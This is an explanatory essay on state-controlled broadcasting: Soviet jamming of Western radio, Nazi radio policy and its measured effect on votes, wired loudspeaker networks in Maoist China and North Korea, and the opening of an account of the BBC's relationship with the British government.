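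Access to a tunable radio probably mattered as well. According to Durham's appendix, Estonia had one wired speaker for every 16.8 people in 1961 and one tunable set for every 6.6 in 1962, so tuning was much easier there than in the Soviet Union as a whole. Parta later found some of the highest rates of listening to foreign broadcasts in the Baltic republics, which included Estonia. This is only suggestive, because nationalist feeling was also strong there and the two sets of figures are decades apart.

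Parta believes that foreign radio helped to form democratic attitudes, but he acknowledges that a correlation does not prove this. The people most critical of the Soviet system listened most, and many of them may have been critical before they tuned in. He suggests that for them the broadcasts may have done little more than reinforce existing views.

### Jamming and its limits

The Soviet state countered foreign stations mainly by jamming them, transmitting noise or another programme on the same frequency. It also set criminal penalties for spreading what people had heard, whereas Nazi Germany had made listening to foreign stations itself a crime.

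Parta (2007), in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, dates the start of Soviet jamming of Voice of America and the BBC to 1948. The state suspended this jamming when relations with the West improved, from 1963 to 1968 and from 1973 until the early 1980s, and ended it in 1987. The state jammed Radio Liberty continuously from the station's first day in March 1953 until November 1988.

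In a survey from the early 1980s, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than before the latest round of jamming began, and they also listened for shorter periods. Yet by 1984 the weekly audience had returned to its 1980 level. Jamming therefore reduced how much people heard more than it reduced the number of listeners.

Radio Liberty's weekly audience rose from 10% of adults in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989, after the Soviet Union stopped jamming it. The largest increases came in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest, which is good evidence that jamming had kept listeners away. But most of the new listeners came from other Western stations, and the total audience for foreign radio grew only slightly. For many people, then, jamming had determined which foreign station they heard. At the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent considerably more on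 jamming Western broadcasts than Western governments spent on making them.

The state also tried to win listeners back with better programmes. A Party decree of June 1962 ordered improvements to radio for "active counteraction against hostile radio propaganda". Moscow's service for the Soviet Far East went from 35 hours a week to broadcasting around the clock. In 1964 the state launched Mayak, a station that combined frequent news with popular music, much as Western stations did. The authorities also used its signal for jamming.

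Competition thus improved Soviet radio after decades of captive listening had failed to do so. Some evidence suggests that better domestic media could reduce demand for foreign stations. Between 1985 and 1986, the weekly audience for Western radio fell from 25.6% of adults to 18.9%. Jamming does not explain the fall, because the major stations faced it in both years. Parta connects the fall with the policies of Mikhail Gorbachev, under whom Soviet newspapers and broadcasts became livelier and less censored. The audience grew again from 1987, as jamming ended and political debate intensified, even though Soviet media were more open than they had been for decades.

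## Radio in Weimar and Nazi Germany

Researchers can compare the effects of German radio under different governments. Its transmitters and audience changed little between late 1932 and early 1933, but control of the programmes passed from governments that had mostly kept the Nazis off the air to Hitler's. No such comparison is possible for Soviet radio, because the Communist Party controlled it throughout the decades of the wired speaker.

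### State control before Hitler

German radio was never independent under the Weimar Republic, the democracy of 1919 to 1933. The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. From 1925 the Postal Ministry held most of the votes in their umbrella organisation, according to *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters (1932)* from German History in Documents and Images. Officials censored political broadcasts, so most stations kept to entertainment and carried nothing about the 1928 parliamentary election campaign.

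This changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations. The government used radio to campaign against the proposal, and political broadcasts became steadily more common. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compiled a list of politicians' radio appearances from 1923 to March 1933 for *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party except the Nazis and the Communists received airtime. In the presidential campaign of spring 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could use the radio against Hitler. Before the July 1932 election, when Chancellor Franz von Papen was seeking closer ties with the Nazis, they had three appearances and government representatives had 16. The Nazis had none before the November election.

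Papen's government also tightened the state's hold on the broadcasters. It issued new guidelines in July 1932 and nationalised the regional companies in November. Commissioners now supervised the content of every programme, and the government received daily airtime for its own messages, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Die Richtlinien für die Neuordnung des Rundfunks (1932)*. The reform abolished the committees through which political parties had helped to supervise radio, which in practice removed a check on the government. An article from the time in the collection of the German literature archive DLA Marbach notes that people also called this step "depoliticisation".

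Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the new government inherited the Weimar broadcasting system. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, Nazi politicians made 28 radio appearances, compared with four in the previous ten years. Hitler alone spoke 16 times. The Nazis' coalition partner, the German National People's Party, appeared 12 times, and the government shut out every other party. The government dominated the election campaign on radio before it had complete control of the stations, which it gained only in the autumn, partly by replacing staff it considered unreliable. Post-war German broadcasting law set out to prevent a government from dominating a campaign in this way.

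### The People's Receiver

The new government controlled the programmes, but most Germans could not hear them at home. About a quarter of households had a radio in 1933, and fewer than one in ten working-class households did. The regime responded with the People's Receiver (*Volksempfänger*), a cheap standard radio. *Mythen um den Volksempfänger* (König 2003) dates the political decision to the second half of March 1933, although manufacturers had used the name in advertisements since at least 1926.

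According to Inventing Europe's *Keeping listeners 'close to home'?*, all the major manufacturers had to produce the VE 301 radio. The Nazis had first replaced the leaders of the radio industry's association, which then took on the project but still argued over the price and the number of sets. The model number commemorated 30 January, the date of Hitler's appointment. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, presented the radio at the Berlin radio exhibition in August 1933. Buyers took more than 100,000 on the opening day, according to Michael Hensle's 2000 article in the journal of the Studienkreis Rundfunk und Geschichte, a society for the history of broadcasting.

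Households did not have to buy a People's Receiver, but the regime tried hard to persuade them to. It sent vans with loudspeakers, films and live performers into villages, and in 1938 these drew almost 545,000 visitors. In one cartoon film, an army of People's Receivers stormed a backward village and rescued its farmers with good advice. The authorities also lent households radios free for two weeks, and claimed that 30% of these households then became regular listeners.

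The first model cost 76 Reichsmarks. A family could pay 7.25 marks down and 18 monthly instalments of 4.40 through its electricity company, for a total of 86.45. The manufacturers cut the cash price to 59 marks in 1937, and in 1938 a smaller set went on sale for 35 marks. The original sold almost 1.5 million units in its first two seasons, but annual sales fell from 850,000 in 1934/35 to 350,000 in 1936/37. The smaller set revived the market and sold 2.8 million units by 1943. About nine in ten of its buyers had never owned a radio.

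Official statistics recorded 25.4 registered radios per 100 households in 1933, 57.1 in April 1939 and 65.1 in 1941. These figures slightly overstate how many homes had a radio, because they include office radios and second sets. They are still well below the 70% of households that Latour (1963) gives for the outbreak of war. König attributes about 40% of the growth between 1933 and 1941 to the People's Receiver.

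Radio was also spreading quickly outside Germany. Between 1934 and 1942, the number of listeners rose by 174% in Germany, by 231% in Norway and by 286% in France, which had started from lower levels. In Sweden the number rose by 138%, and the country still had more radios per person than Germany. In the United States, 80% to 90% of households had a radio by 1940/41. Many Germans would therefore probably have bought a radio even without the People's Receiver.

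Running costs were a bigger barrier to radio ownership for poorer families than the purchase price. All listeners except a minority with very low incomes paid the state a licence fee of 2 marks a month. The postal ministry estimated that with the fee, electricity, a programme magazine and instalments, even the 35-mark set cost about 6.20 marks a month in its first year. About half of German households lived on roughly 160 marks a month. In a 1937 survey, households with about that income spent just under 5 marks a month on education, entertainment and leisure combined.

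Cutting the licence fee would have brought radio to more of the workers Goebbels most wanted to reach. But the fee funded most of his own ministry, the post office used its share to subsidise other work, and neither agreed to a cut. Radio remained mainly a middle-class medium, and König concludes that only a minority of working-class households had a set.

The regime also learned that people tire of political speeches. In 1933 German radio broadcast 50 speeches by Hitler alone. It then moved towards entertainment, and music made up about two-thirds of the schedule between 1933 and 1939. Broadcasting officials reasoned that entertainment would attract regular listeners, who would also hear political messages and have less reason to look for foreign stations.

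The regime preferred people to listen to important speeches together. It ordered state offices, schools and party organisations to do so, and pressed factories and restaurants to join in. A party publication told radio owners to open their doors and windows on national holidays so that neighbours without a set could hear. But passers-by and customers often paid little attention.

### Whether it could receive foreign stations

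Many accounts hold that the state designed the People's Receiver so that it could not receive foreign broadcasts. *The People's Receiver* (2015), a page by the New York design museum Cooper Hewitt, says the set picked up only the nearest local stations. Latour counted the set's limited range among its advantages for the regime.

König found no evidence that the Volksempfänger was designed to block foreign stations. It covered the full medium-wave and long-wave bands because the regime wanted listeners to receive both their regional station and the national one. Large European stations used the same bands, so to block them engineers would have had to build in filters for particular frequencies and vary them by region.

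Tests for the radio industry in 1933 confirmed this. The set usually received the regional and national stations during the day, and also larger German and foreign ones in the evening. A listener in Leipzig wrote to *N.S.-Funk*, a Nazi radio magazine, that he had heard Vienna and several foreign stations on his first evening with only a crude indoor aerial. The magazine would hardly have printed his letter if the regime had been trying to hide this ability. Nazi publicity presented long-distance reception as a sign of quality.

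Reception was far from perfect, however. The set had no short-wave band, so it could not pick up stations overseas. Separating distant stations took practice because the user had to turn two knobs at once. Most models had only numbers on the dial, whereas other radios showed city names. *Strafurteilen zum Trotz, sein Ohr dem Ausland geliehen*, Hensle's study of illegal listening in south-western Germany, reports that a basic People's Receiver was usually too weak there to pick up stations such as Radio Moscow. The myth thus exaggerates a real limitation, but the regime relied on criminal law rather than that limitation to keep foreign news out.

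### The ban on foreign listening

Before the war the authorities mainly pursued people who listened to Radio Moscow in groups. In September 1933 the Gestapo, the secret police, ordered its officers to send regular participants to concentration camps. From 1936 prosecutors could treat group listening, sometimes even within a family, as preparation for high treason.

In January 1937 Goebbels drafted a law that would have set a minimum sentence of two years in prison for tuning in to a communist station. Hitler withdrew it because he thought it unworkable, and Goebbels noted in his diary that it would have led to denunciations. He also recorded a plan to speed up the expansion of wired radio in Germany and use wireless only for propaganda abroad. The plan would have given Germany a network close to the Soviet one, but when war began millions of households still had radios they could tune.

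On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Goebbels proposed a ban on all foreign stations. Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, objected that the ban would look like proof that the government did not trust its people, who would then stop trusting German news. He also expected a large number of denunciations. The council of ministers responsible for wartime laws also opposed the proposal. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, mistakenly believed the council had agreed and took the proposal to Hitler, who approved it, removing only a provision for collecting people's radios.

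Anyone who deliberately listened to foreign stations now faced penal servitude, or ordinary prison in less serious cases, and the loss of their radio. Anyone who spread foreign news that might weaken the country's resistance faced penal servitude or, in especially serious cases, death. The ban covered stations in neutral Switzerland and even in Germany's ally Italy, and the authorities prosecuted people who had listened only to music.

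Only the Gestapo could start a prosecution. Its head office told local branches to choose clear cases that would lead to exemplary sentences. German History in Documents and Images' *Decree by the Ministerial Council for the Defense of the Reich* reports more than 2,200 arrests in the first ten months. Germany had about 12.6 million registered radios in April 1940, or roughly 5,700 for each arrest. The police relied heavily on informers, so a neighbour or relative was more dangerous to a listener than any technical surveillance.

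The ban did not stop people from listening. In December 1939 Goebbels complained in his diary that Germans were tuning in to foreign stations a great deal, and he ordered harsh, publicized sentences. In 1941 the Nazi Party began attaching warning tags to the tuning knobs of radios. The security service of the SS reported that people found the tags insulting, and its Munich office feared that they might draw attention to the fact that people could listen to foreign stations. One metalworker confessed that he had kept listening after a party official brought him the tag, because his curiosity was stronger than his fear.

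Listening to foreign stations seems to have increased when official news was least satisfactory. When Hess flew to Britain in May 1941, the government took three days to explain it. The president of Stuttgart's higher regional court thought that people listened to foreign stations more in those days than at any earlier point in the war. The battle of Stalingrad in 1942 and 1943 gave families another reason to listen, since Soviet radio read out the names of German prisoners. In a US Army survey in the Hesse-Nassau region in 1945, 23% of those who admitted foreign listening said that Stalingrad had prompted it. Hensle warns that the survey has serious flaws, and some respondents may have wanted to please the occupiers.

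Officials considered locking radios to particular stations or removing their short-wave parts, but abandoned the idea because of the cost and technical effort. In 1943 a regional party leader suggested confiscating a tenth of all radios as a warning. Goebbels refused because radio was his best means of leading the people. The regime had spent ten years putting tunable radios into homes, and it could not confiscate them to cut off foreign stations without also losing its own audience.

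### How radio affected votes

Adena and colleagues compared places with better and worse reception to study whether broadcasts changed anyone's mind, which the number of radios and the laws on listening do not show. They calculated signal strength in each district from the terrain and the location and power of the transmitters. Districts with stronger signals generally had more radio licences, so the researchers could also predict what share of households in a district had a licence.

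Districts with good reception differed from others in many ways, not least because engineers put transmitters near cities. The researchers therefore adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large town, occupations, religion, unemployment and earlier voting, among other things. They then estimated, in simplified form:

change in Nazi vote share = a + b × radio exposure + other characteristics + error

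Exposure is the predicted number of licences per 100 households. The coefficient b is the percentage-point change in the Nazi vote since the previous election for each additional predicted licence per 100 households. If radio mattered because of its content, b should change sign when control of the content changed, and it did. The estimates below compare two districts, one with 8.2 more predicted licences per 100 households than the other, which is a typical difference.

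| Election | What radio carried | Estimated effect on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No party politics | No significant effect |
| September 1930 | News that favoured the government, with no airtime for the Nazis | Growth since 1928 was 1.8 percentage points smaller |
| March 1933 | Nazi campaign broadcasts | Growth since November 1932 was about 1 percentage point larger |

If places with good reception had simply been less attracted to Nazism, the difference should have appeared in 1928, before radio became political. The effect still changed sign when the researchers used signal strength from a single date for both elections, so the spread of transmitters cannot explain the change. They could not rule out every hidden difference between districts, but such a difference would have to have lowered the Nazi vote in 1930 and raised it in 1933.

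These effects were modest but not trivial. In March 1933 b was 0.128 and the average district had 22.83 predicted licences per 100 households, which gives an effect of about 2.9 percentage points. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, and without radio they would have won about 41%. The same calculation for 1930 suggests that radio reduced the Nazi vote from 22.3% to 18.2%.

The lost votes could have mattered in 1933. Later that March, Goebbels told broadcasting executives that radio had to win over the 48% the government still lacked, which implies that the coalition had about 52%. Without the 2.9 points, it would have fallen just short of half, unless its smaller partner had picked up some of them. Losing the majority might not have saved democracy, because the government had already suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and another party, the Catholic Centre, later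 helped it pass the law that let Hitler rule without parliament.

Radio appears to have been more persuasive against the Nazis than for them. Assuming that four voters listened to each licensed radio, the researchers estimate that broadcasts persuaded 36.8% of the relevant audience not to vote for extremists in 1930, but only 9.8% to vote for the Nazis in 1933. The 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom had a radio. Dissuading people from voting for a party is also easier than winning their votes, since they can stay at home.

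The People's Receiver did not affect these results, because it went on sale five months after the March 1933 election. The study measures access to any radio. Germany already had mass unemployment, political violence and a weak parliament, so voters in a calmer country might have reacted less to the same broadcasts.

### Party membership and persecution

Radio also seems to have helped the Nazi Party to recruit. Adena and colleagues compared radio reception with party membership records in 613 districts. In 1932 reception was not significantly related to the number of new members, but between February and May 1933 more people joined where the signal was stronger. They estimate that radio accounted for 58% of new members in the first two months of Nazi control. This figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect, because it relies on a comparison with a hypothetical Germany without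 radio. Some people may have joined because the broadcasts convinced them that the party was right, and others because they learned that it now controlled jobs and promotions.

For the later 1930s, the researchers looked for signs that ordinary people took part in persecution. Nobody counted denunciations of Jews by city, so as a proxy they used the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before mass deportation became systematic. Earlier research had found that most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by local people. The researchers also counted antisemitic letters from readers to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

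A radio signal one standard deviation stronger in 1937 was associated with 21% more deportations, or about two and a half more people in an average city, and with 22% more letters. Reception had no significant effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials themselves had organised. Deportations are only a rough measure of what neighbours did, because they also depended on the zeal of local officials.

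Among cities that had a Jewish community in the 14th century, the effect of Nazi radio varied with whether residents had attacked that community during the Black Death, when many Christians blamed Jews for the plague. Where they had, the effect was between 2.6 and 3.8 times the average. Where they had not, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

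Radio also had a larger effect on deportations and letters where more people had voted in 1924 for an extreme nationalist party allied with the Nazis, a more recent measure of prejudice than violence six centuries earlier. This measure did not show propaganda backfiring, so the evidence for backfiring is weaker than the evidence that existing prejudice strengthened radio's effect.

Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false lost trust in the regime and became less willing to help it. Some may have become more willing to hide Jews. If listeners had learned from radio only that they could attack Jews without punishment, the broadcasts probably would not have reduced hostility anywhere. At least part of radio's influence therefore probably came from changing what listeners believed, and it could change those beliefs in either direction.

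## Household loudspeakers in Maoist China and North Korea

After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communist Party followed the Soviet model and built the kind of wired loudspeaker network that Goebbels had only planned for Germany. By the 1970s the network had about 100 million loudspeakers. North Korea began a smaller one in the 1950s and still uses it.

### How speakers reached Chinese homes

In 1950 China had about a million radios, nearly all in cities, and roughly four-fifths of the population could not read. At first the Party relied more on people than on equipment. Local "monitors" wrote down the news from Beijing and copied it onto blackboards, or carried a radio from village to village to play it for crowds. Elsewhere a schoolteacher might stand on a platform at mealtimes and read the news through a tin megaphone. China had some 170,000 of these shouting posts by 1953, according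 to *Revolutionary Echoes* (Li, 2020).

Wired loudspeakers began to replace the monitors in the mid-1950s, as the state collectivised farming. Like the Soviet exchanges, county stations relayed programmes from the capital and the province to speakers in village squares, dining halls and, increasingly, homes. Many stations borrowed telephone lines, which caused friction. *Radio Broadcasting in Communist China* (Liu, 1964) reports that some counties reserved certain hours for broadcasting, while in others the telephone operator refused to share the line.

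Chinese officials said they chose wired speakers over radios because of cost and control. They estimated that a station with 150 speakers cost 7,000 yuan to build and 90 yuan a month to maintain, while 150 radios would cost 20,000 yuan and at least 1,500 a month. They also assumed that each radio needed an operator, so they were apparently thinking of sets for group listening rather than a family's own radio.

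Liu's figures up to 1959 cover the whole country. His figure for 1963 and Li's later ones cover only the countryside:

| Date | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|
| 1952 | 16,200 |
| 1955 | 90,500 |
| 1958 | 2,987,500 |
| 1959 | 4,570,000 |
| 1963 | more than 4.5 million |
| Before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 | 8.5 million |
| 1973 | 93 million |

All of these come from official sources. Liu suspected that the early plans were too ambitious for a country so short of electricity. Li attributes the later jump partly to a 1969 decision to pay for county networks from the national budget instead of local budgets.

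Most of the later speakers were small indoor ones. The Beijing suburbs had 85,000 powerful outdoor loudspeakers in 1958, but only 29,000 two years later. By 1970 the suburbs had 770,000 speakers, most of them quieter ones hung in homes and courtyards. Fewer than half remained by 1978.

### Work orders, weather and public criticism

Liu reconstructed a typical evening's schedule on one county station in Shandong province. It opened at 8.30 with the national news, followed by a provincial programme for farmers, opera, the weather, a short county programme and a talk on farming methods. The county government was supposed to choose the local news, but Liu concluded that the Party secretary usually controlled the station and also used it to give orders.

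Villages often had a microphone too. Li cites a study of Chen Village, which put up about 30 speakers in 1966. Each morning the village broadcaster woke the women first, so that they could feed the pigs and make breakfast before their husbands got up. She broadcast for two hours in the morning and two in the evening. Half of that time went to provincial radio and half to village news and encouragement.

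The loudspeaker wires carried sound only one way, so the broadcaster gathered information in person. Political counsellors in the work teams kept her informed, and she sometimes cycled between groups of labourers to see for herself. When villagers saw her coming, they joked nervously that anyone who slacked would soon be named over the loudspeakers. She mostly praised people, and she encouraged the teams to compete.

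Even families that disliked the political songs had good reason to leave the speaker on. Few villagers owned a clock before the 1980s, and the speaker announced when to start work, when to attend a meeting and when to expect frost. During a flood in 1956, the station in Sihong County, Jiangsu province, called out 130,000 people, about a third of the population, to save crops and repair roads. Officials also used broadcasts for political campaigns. According to the *Introduction Excerpt for Seeking News, Making China*, 600,000 people in Shandong set out to kill sparrows, which the state had declared a pest, when the Jinan radio station gave the order at 4.30 one May morning.

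Loudspeakers could also terrify people. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and society, young militants known as Red Guards used them to summon professors for public humiliation. One woman from Beijing told Li that the faction in power would broadcast orders for denounced people to appear for interrogation, then hold a ticking alarm clock to the microphone. Her father had been denounced, and the sound frightened the whole family even when nobody read out his name.

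During the Cultural Revolution, the Party lost control of many of its loudspeakers. Rival factions fought over a broadcasting station in the centre of Chongqing in August 1967. Two factions at a Shanghai university agreed to use its station on alternate days and broadcast nothing on Sundays. Durham had warned that anyone who seized the Soviet network would gain its captive audience. In China, domestic factions gained such an audience without a foreign invasion.

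Even a loyal official could lose control of the speakers by accident. In 1974 a Party secretary near Shanghai turned on his village's amplifier at about three in the morning to warn of a typhoon, without noticing that a radio connected to it was also on. More than 200 home speakers then carried a Taiwanese broadcast that encouraged defection and described shortages of food and clothing in the Chinese countryside. Every household in the village had a speaker except those the state classed as political enemies, so officials there seem to have wanted the speakers more for organising people they trusted than for converting opponents.

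### How villagers used the speakers

Most villagers had no other regular source of outside news. They had no television, film shows were rare, and only officials received newspapers. A woman from rural Gansu recalled that her village had no electric light, but that everyone could hear the broadcasts.

People did not necessarily value the speakers enough to look after them. A former broadcaster from Hebei told Li that villagers welcomed them at first and could switch them on and off with a cord, but rarely paid for repairs. Many speakers failed because of poor materials and careless wiring, which also electrocuted some people. Villagers who disliked the noise or wanted the parts put others out of use. According to a saying of the time, a network took one year to build, was in chaos by the second and had stopped working by the third. The total of 93 million therefore probably overstates how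 many speakers people could hear.

Villagers who had access to a radio often preferred it to the loudspeaker. One young man the state had sent from the city to work in Manchuria remembered that local people came to the dormitories to listen to the newcomers' radios and sometimes asked them to buy sets in Shanghai.

The state tried to stop such radios from receiving foreign stations. In 1950 about 40% of Shanghai's quarter of a million sets could receive Voice of America on short wave. The police planned to have 800 technicians disable this function, but some owners never registered their radios or handed them over. Several told Li that they were still listening to short-wave stations in the 1960s and 1970s. Their memories show that some people evaded the rules, but not how many.

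In 1977, the year after Mao's death, the broadcasting authorities ordered the powerful outdoor loudspeakers removed because of the noise, except for those that residents wanted to keep and that disturbed nobody. The magazine The World of Chinese links the decline of the rest of the network to the growth of county television in the 1980s.

### Broadcasts and violence in the Cultural Revolution

The central broadcasts were in Mandarin, which many Chinese people did not speak. According to one estimate, in counties with a different local dialect, only about 15% of listeners could follow them. Ou and Xiong (2017), in *Linguistic Barriers to State Capacity and Ideology*, used these differences in comprehension to study whether broadcasting contributed to the violence. If the content of the broadcasts mattered, radio should have had a larger effect where people understood it.

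The researchers took the number of people killed in each county between June 1966 and December 1971 from official local histories. They had no data on where the loudspeakers were, so they used the number of radio stations in each province in 1962, which ranged from one to ten, as a proxy. In simplified form, they estimated:

share of population killed = a + b × stations + c × Mandarin + d × (stations × Mandarin) + other characteristics + error

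*Mandarin* is 1 if people in the county mainly spoke Mandarin and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the effect of one more station in counties where people mainly spoke another dialect, and d is the additional effect in Mandarin-speaking counties. The estimate of b was close to zero. The estimate of d was about 0.015 percentage points, or 15 more deaths per 100,000 people for each extra station, compared with 42 deaths per 100,000 in the average county.

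A province with many stations might also have had a stronger Party organisation, but this design accounts for that, because a stronger Party should have affected all the province's counties, whatever their dialect. The comparison would still mislead if Mandarin-speaking counties in provinces with many stations were more violent for some other reason. The proxy is also crude, because the great expansion of rural loudspeakers came after 1969, when the most violent years were over. Village broadcasters also often repeated the news in the local dialect, so people who spoke no Mandarin could still understand it.

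*Mass persuasion and the ideological origins of the Chinese Cultural Revolution* (Ou and Xiong 2021), the published version of the study, measures exposure by radio signal strength and reaches the same conclusion. Counties with stronger signals had more killings, mainly where people understood Mandarin better. Together the two versions are fairly good evidence that broadcasting made the violence worse. They are weaker evidence that it did so by persuading people, because listeners who understood the broadcasts also learned whom the campaign was targeting and that they could attack those people with little risk of punishment. Chinese radio never broadcast the other side, so neither version could make the German study's comparison between hostile and favourable broadcasts about the same party.

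Ou and Xiong also looked for lasting effects on belief. In their 2017 draft, Mandarin speakers who were between 12 and 21 when the Cultural Revolution began were more likely to join the Communist Party later. Membership is a poor measure of belief because people may also join to help their careers. The published study also reports differences in attitudes to wealth and inequality, which are more direct evidence of belief.

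### North Korea's Third Broadcast

North Korea's wired network, known as the Third Broadcast or Third Network, also combines national and local programmes. 38 North's *New Life for the Third Network* cites an American intelligence estimate that the network grew from 5,000 speakers in 1953 to 794,000 at the end of 1961. State media declared it complete in 1982. During the 1990s famine, people stripped out wires and speakers to sell as scrap, and the network never fully recovered. But the state put speakers in new homes in 2020, and early in 2021 Kim Jong Un called for improvements to the network nationwide.

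North Korea's household speakers carry programmes from Pyongyang for much of the day. For a few hours, provinces or cities add local news, practical information and calls to work. People who have left the country say these local programmes also name people under arrest. Foreign monitors cannot pick up the wired broadcasts, so officials can use them for subjects they would rather hide from other countries. When North Korea passed a law against foreign media in December 2020, no outlet that outsiders can monitor published the penalties. 38 North considers it almost certain that officials used the speakers to explain them.

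In March 2024, North Korean inspectors were going door to door to check for working speakers, according to Radio Free Asia's *Hardwired for propaganda*. A resident of North Hamgyong province said that a post office inspector came with the head of the neighbourhood watch, who later collected 7,000 won (about 82 US cents) from each household without a working speaker. Officials warned that these households would miss the Party's instructions in an emergency.

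The residents complained of static and power cuts. One said that nobody would listen even if the sound were good, because the programmes did not help people make a living. Radio Free Asia, which is American-funded, relied on anonymous residents of a single province, so the inspections may not have been nationwide. The complaint about the programmes helps to explain why the speaker mattered more in Chen Village, where families needed it to organise their day.

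### Whether listeners can turn the speaker off

The often-repeated claim that nobody can turn off a North Korean speaker rests on thin evidence, according to an article reproduced by the radio blog SWLing Post. In 2011 a French photographer saw a speaker on a farmhouse wall, and his guide told him that people could not switch it off. The narrator of a 2004 documentary said that residents of a Pyongyang apartment block could turn the volume down but not off. An expert on North Korean propaganda who looked for such a speaker in every room he entered never found one.

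Crawford, in *the third and up broadcasts*, describes a speaker with one channel and a volume knob, which usually seems to plug into a wall socket but may sometimes be wired in permanently. Households can presumably unplug the speakers that aren't wired in. Radio Free Asia reports that the speakers broadcast three times a day for an hour or two, which conflicts with the rumour that they run day and night. The obligation to own a working speaker is better documented than any obligation to listen, and a neighbour or inspector can check it much more easily.

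### What people who left can tell researchers

Legal radios in North Korea receive only state stations, and owners have to register them so officials can check for altered tuning. People who want anything else need an altered or smuggled device. Gyuri Kang, who left in 2023, secretly watched South Korean programmes on a television smuggled from China. Hannah Oh, who left in 2019, remembered her surprise at a South Korean sitcom in which debt collectors pursued a man but nobody punished his family. In North Korea, a whole family can suffer for one person's offence. Both women spoke at an event described in 38 North's *The Importance of Foreign Information Access in North Korea* (2025).

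Outsiders cannot survey audiences inside North Korea, so they have to survey people who left. These surveys are likely to exaggerate foreign listening and viewing, because foreign media can be part of the reason people leave. Suppose that 20% of North Koreans watched foreign video and that viewers were four times as likely as others to leave. Viewers would then make up 50% of those who left, two and a half times their share of the population.

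Where people lived also matters, since those near the Chinese border have had better access to smuggled video and more chance to escape. Many escapees describe conditions from years earlier. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, notes that escapes have dropped steeply since the pandemic, which leaves researchers with fewer recent accounts. Kang and Oh were also speaking at an event about the importance of foreign broadcasts, which was unlikely to feature anyone who had found them dull. Parta could check his estimates of the Soviet audience against a survey conducted inside the Soviet Union, but no comparable North Korean survey has come to light.

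### Punishment, phones and the loss of foreign broadcasts

The 2020 law makes distributing large amounts of foreign material punishable by life in a labour camp or death. A second law, from 2023, targets South Korean slang and fonts. Kang said two people she knew were executed for watching and sharing foreign media.

Reports from 2026 suggest that enforcement has become harsher. In September, Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026) reported the execution of students for watching foreign videos. Kim's *UN special envoy calls for North Korea to declare moratorium on death penalty* (2026) reports that in October Elizabeth Salmón, the UN's special rapporteur on North Korean human rights, called for a moratorium on executions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea's Deepening Repression* (2026) notes that she addressed a UN committee later that month, after reports that public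 executions had increased. Outsiders can rarely check individual cases, but even an uncertain report of an execution can deter people from watching foreign videos.

Mobile phones have spread in North Korea, but they do not give most people legal access to foreign information. Williams (2026) estimates in *Beyond Pyongyang* that the country has 6 to 7 million mobile lines, and mobile coverage reaches an estimated 94% of the population. These phones cannot make or receive international calls, and they can only use data on a domestic network. The state can therefore offer people a useful modern device while still restricting foreign information, as it does with wired speakers.

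The state has also tried to make its own media more attractive, with up to four television channels in some areas. It kept its monopoly on legal news through decades when many wired speakers were broken or barely audible, so punishment, jamming and border controls probably did more than the speakers to keep people from using other sources.

Those sources became even scarcer after the American and South Korean governments made cuts in 2025. Foreign radio broadcasts to North Korea fell by 85%, and foreign television broadcasts ended. The larger stations used to transmit on several frequencies at once so that at least one would get through the jamming. Most of the small stations that remain use only one, which North Korea can jam much more easily.

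## The BBC and the British government

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) is the best-known attempt to fund a national broadcaster publicly without letting the government run it. The Soviet, Nazi, Chinese and North Korean governments decided what their stations carried. British governments have promised to let the BBC choose its own programmes, but have kept powers over its funding, leadership and legal existence.

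### Charter, board and licence fee

A group of radio manufacturers set up the BBC as a private company in 1922 under a Post Office licence, and John Reith, an engineer, became its general manager. It depended on the government from the start. Usherwood explains in *The BBC and the General Strike* that its income came from half of the 10-shilling licence fee on each receiver and a 10% tariff on sales of radio sets. In 1927 the government replaced the company with a public corporation that had a monopoly on broadcasting.

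The BBC's constitution is a royal charter, which ministers draft and the monarch formally grants. A separate agreement with the government adds detail. The charter requires the BBC to provide impartial news. *BBC independence*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the charter's promise of independence, "particularly as regards editorial and creative decisions". The next paragraph of the charter makes that promise subject to the rest of the charter, the agreement and the law. A government can therefore narrow the BBC's independence by rewriting those documents.

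Each charter lasts for a limited time, and the current one runs from January 2017 to 31 December 2027. If no new charter replaced it, the BBC would cease to exist at midnight, according to *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government Green Paper (consultation document) that opened the latest review.

The government also helps choose the BBC's board, which sets its strategy and budget. It appoints five of the ten non-executive members: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board appoints the other five and the director-general, who runs the BBC. Executives also sit on the board, so the government's five appointees are not a majority. But the choice of chair is politically valuable because the chair leads the board that hires the director-general.

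Ministers set the licence fee, which is £180 a year according to *UK streaming viewers may pay the BBC licence fee* (Stan, 2026). Households need a licence to watch live television, even if they never watch the BBC. The BBC's income from the fee has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over the past decade. Fewer households now pay it, but ministers can also put financial pressure on the BBC, without mentioning its programmes, by raising the fee more slowly than prices.

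Although the licence fee is hard to avoid, viewers who dislike the BBC's news can change channel at no extra cost. Ofcom, an independent regulator, has a central role in handling complaints about BBC content, so ministers do not have to rule on whether a programme was biased.

### The General Strike of 1926

The BBC was still a private company when it faced its first serious conflict with the government. In May 1926 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, called a general strike in support of coal miners facing wage cuts. It called out 1.5 million workers in transport, printing, steel and other industries (Catterall, 2017, *Winston Churchill and the General Strike*). The strike lasted nine days.

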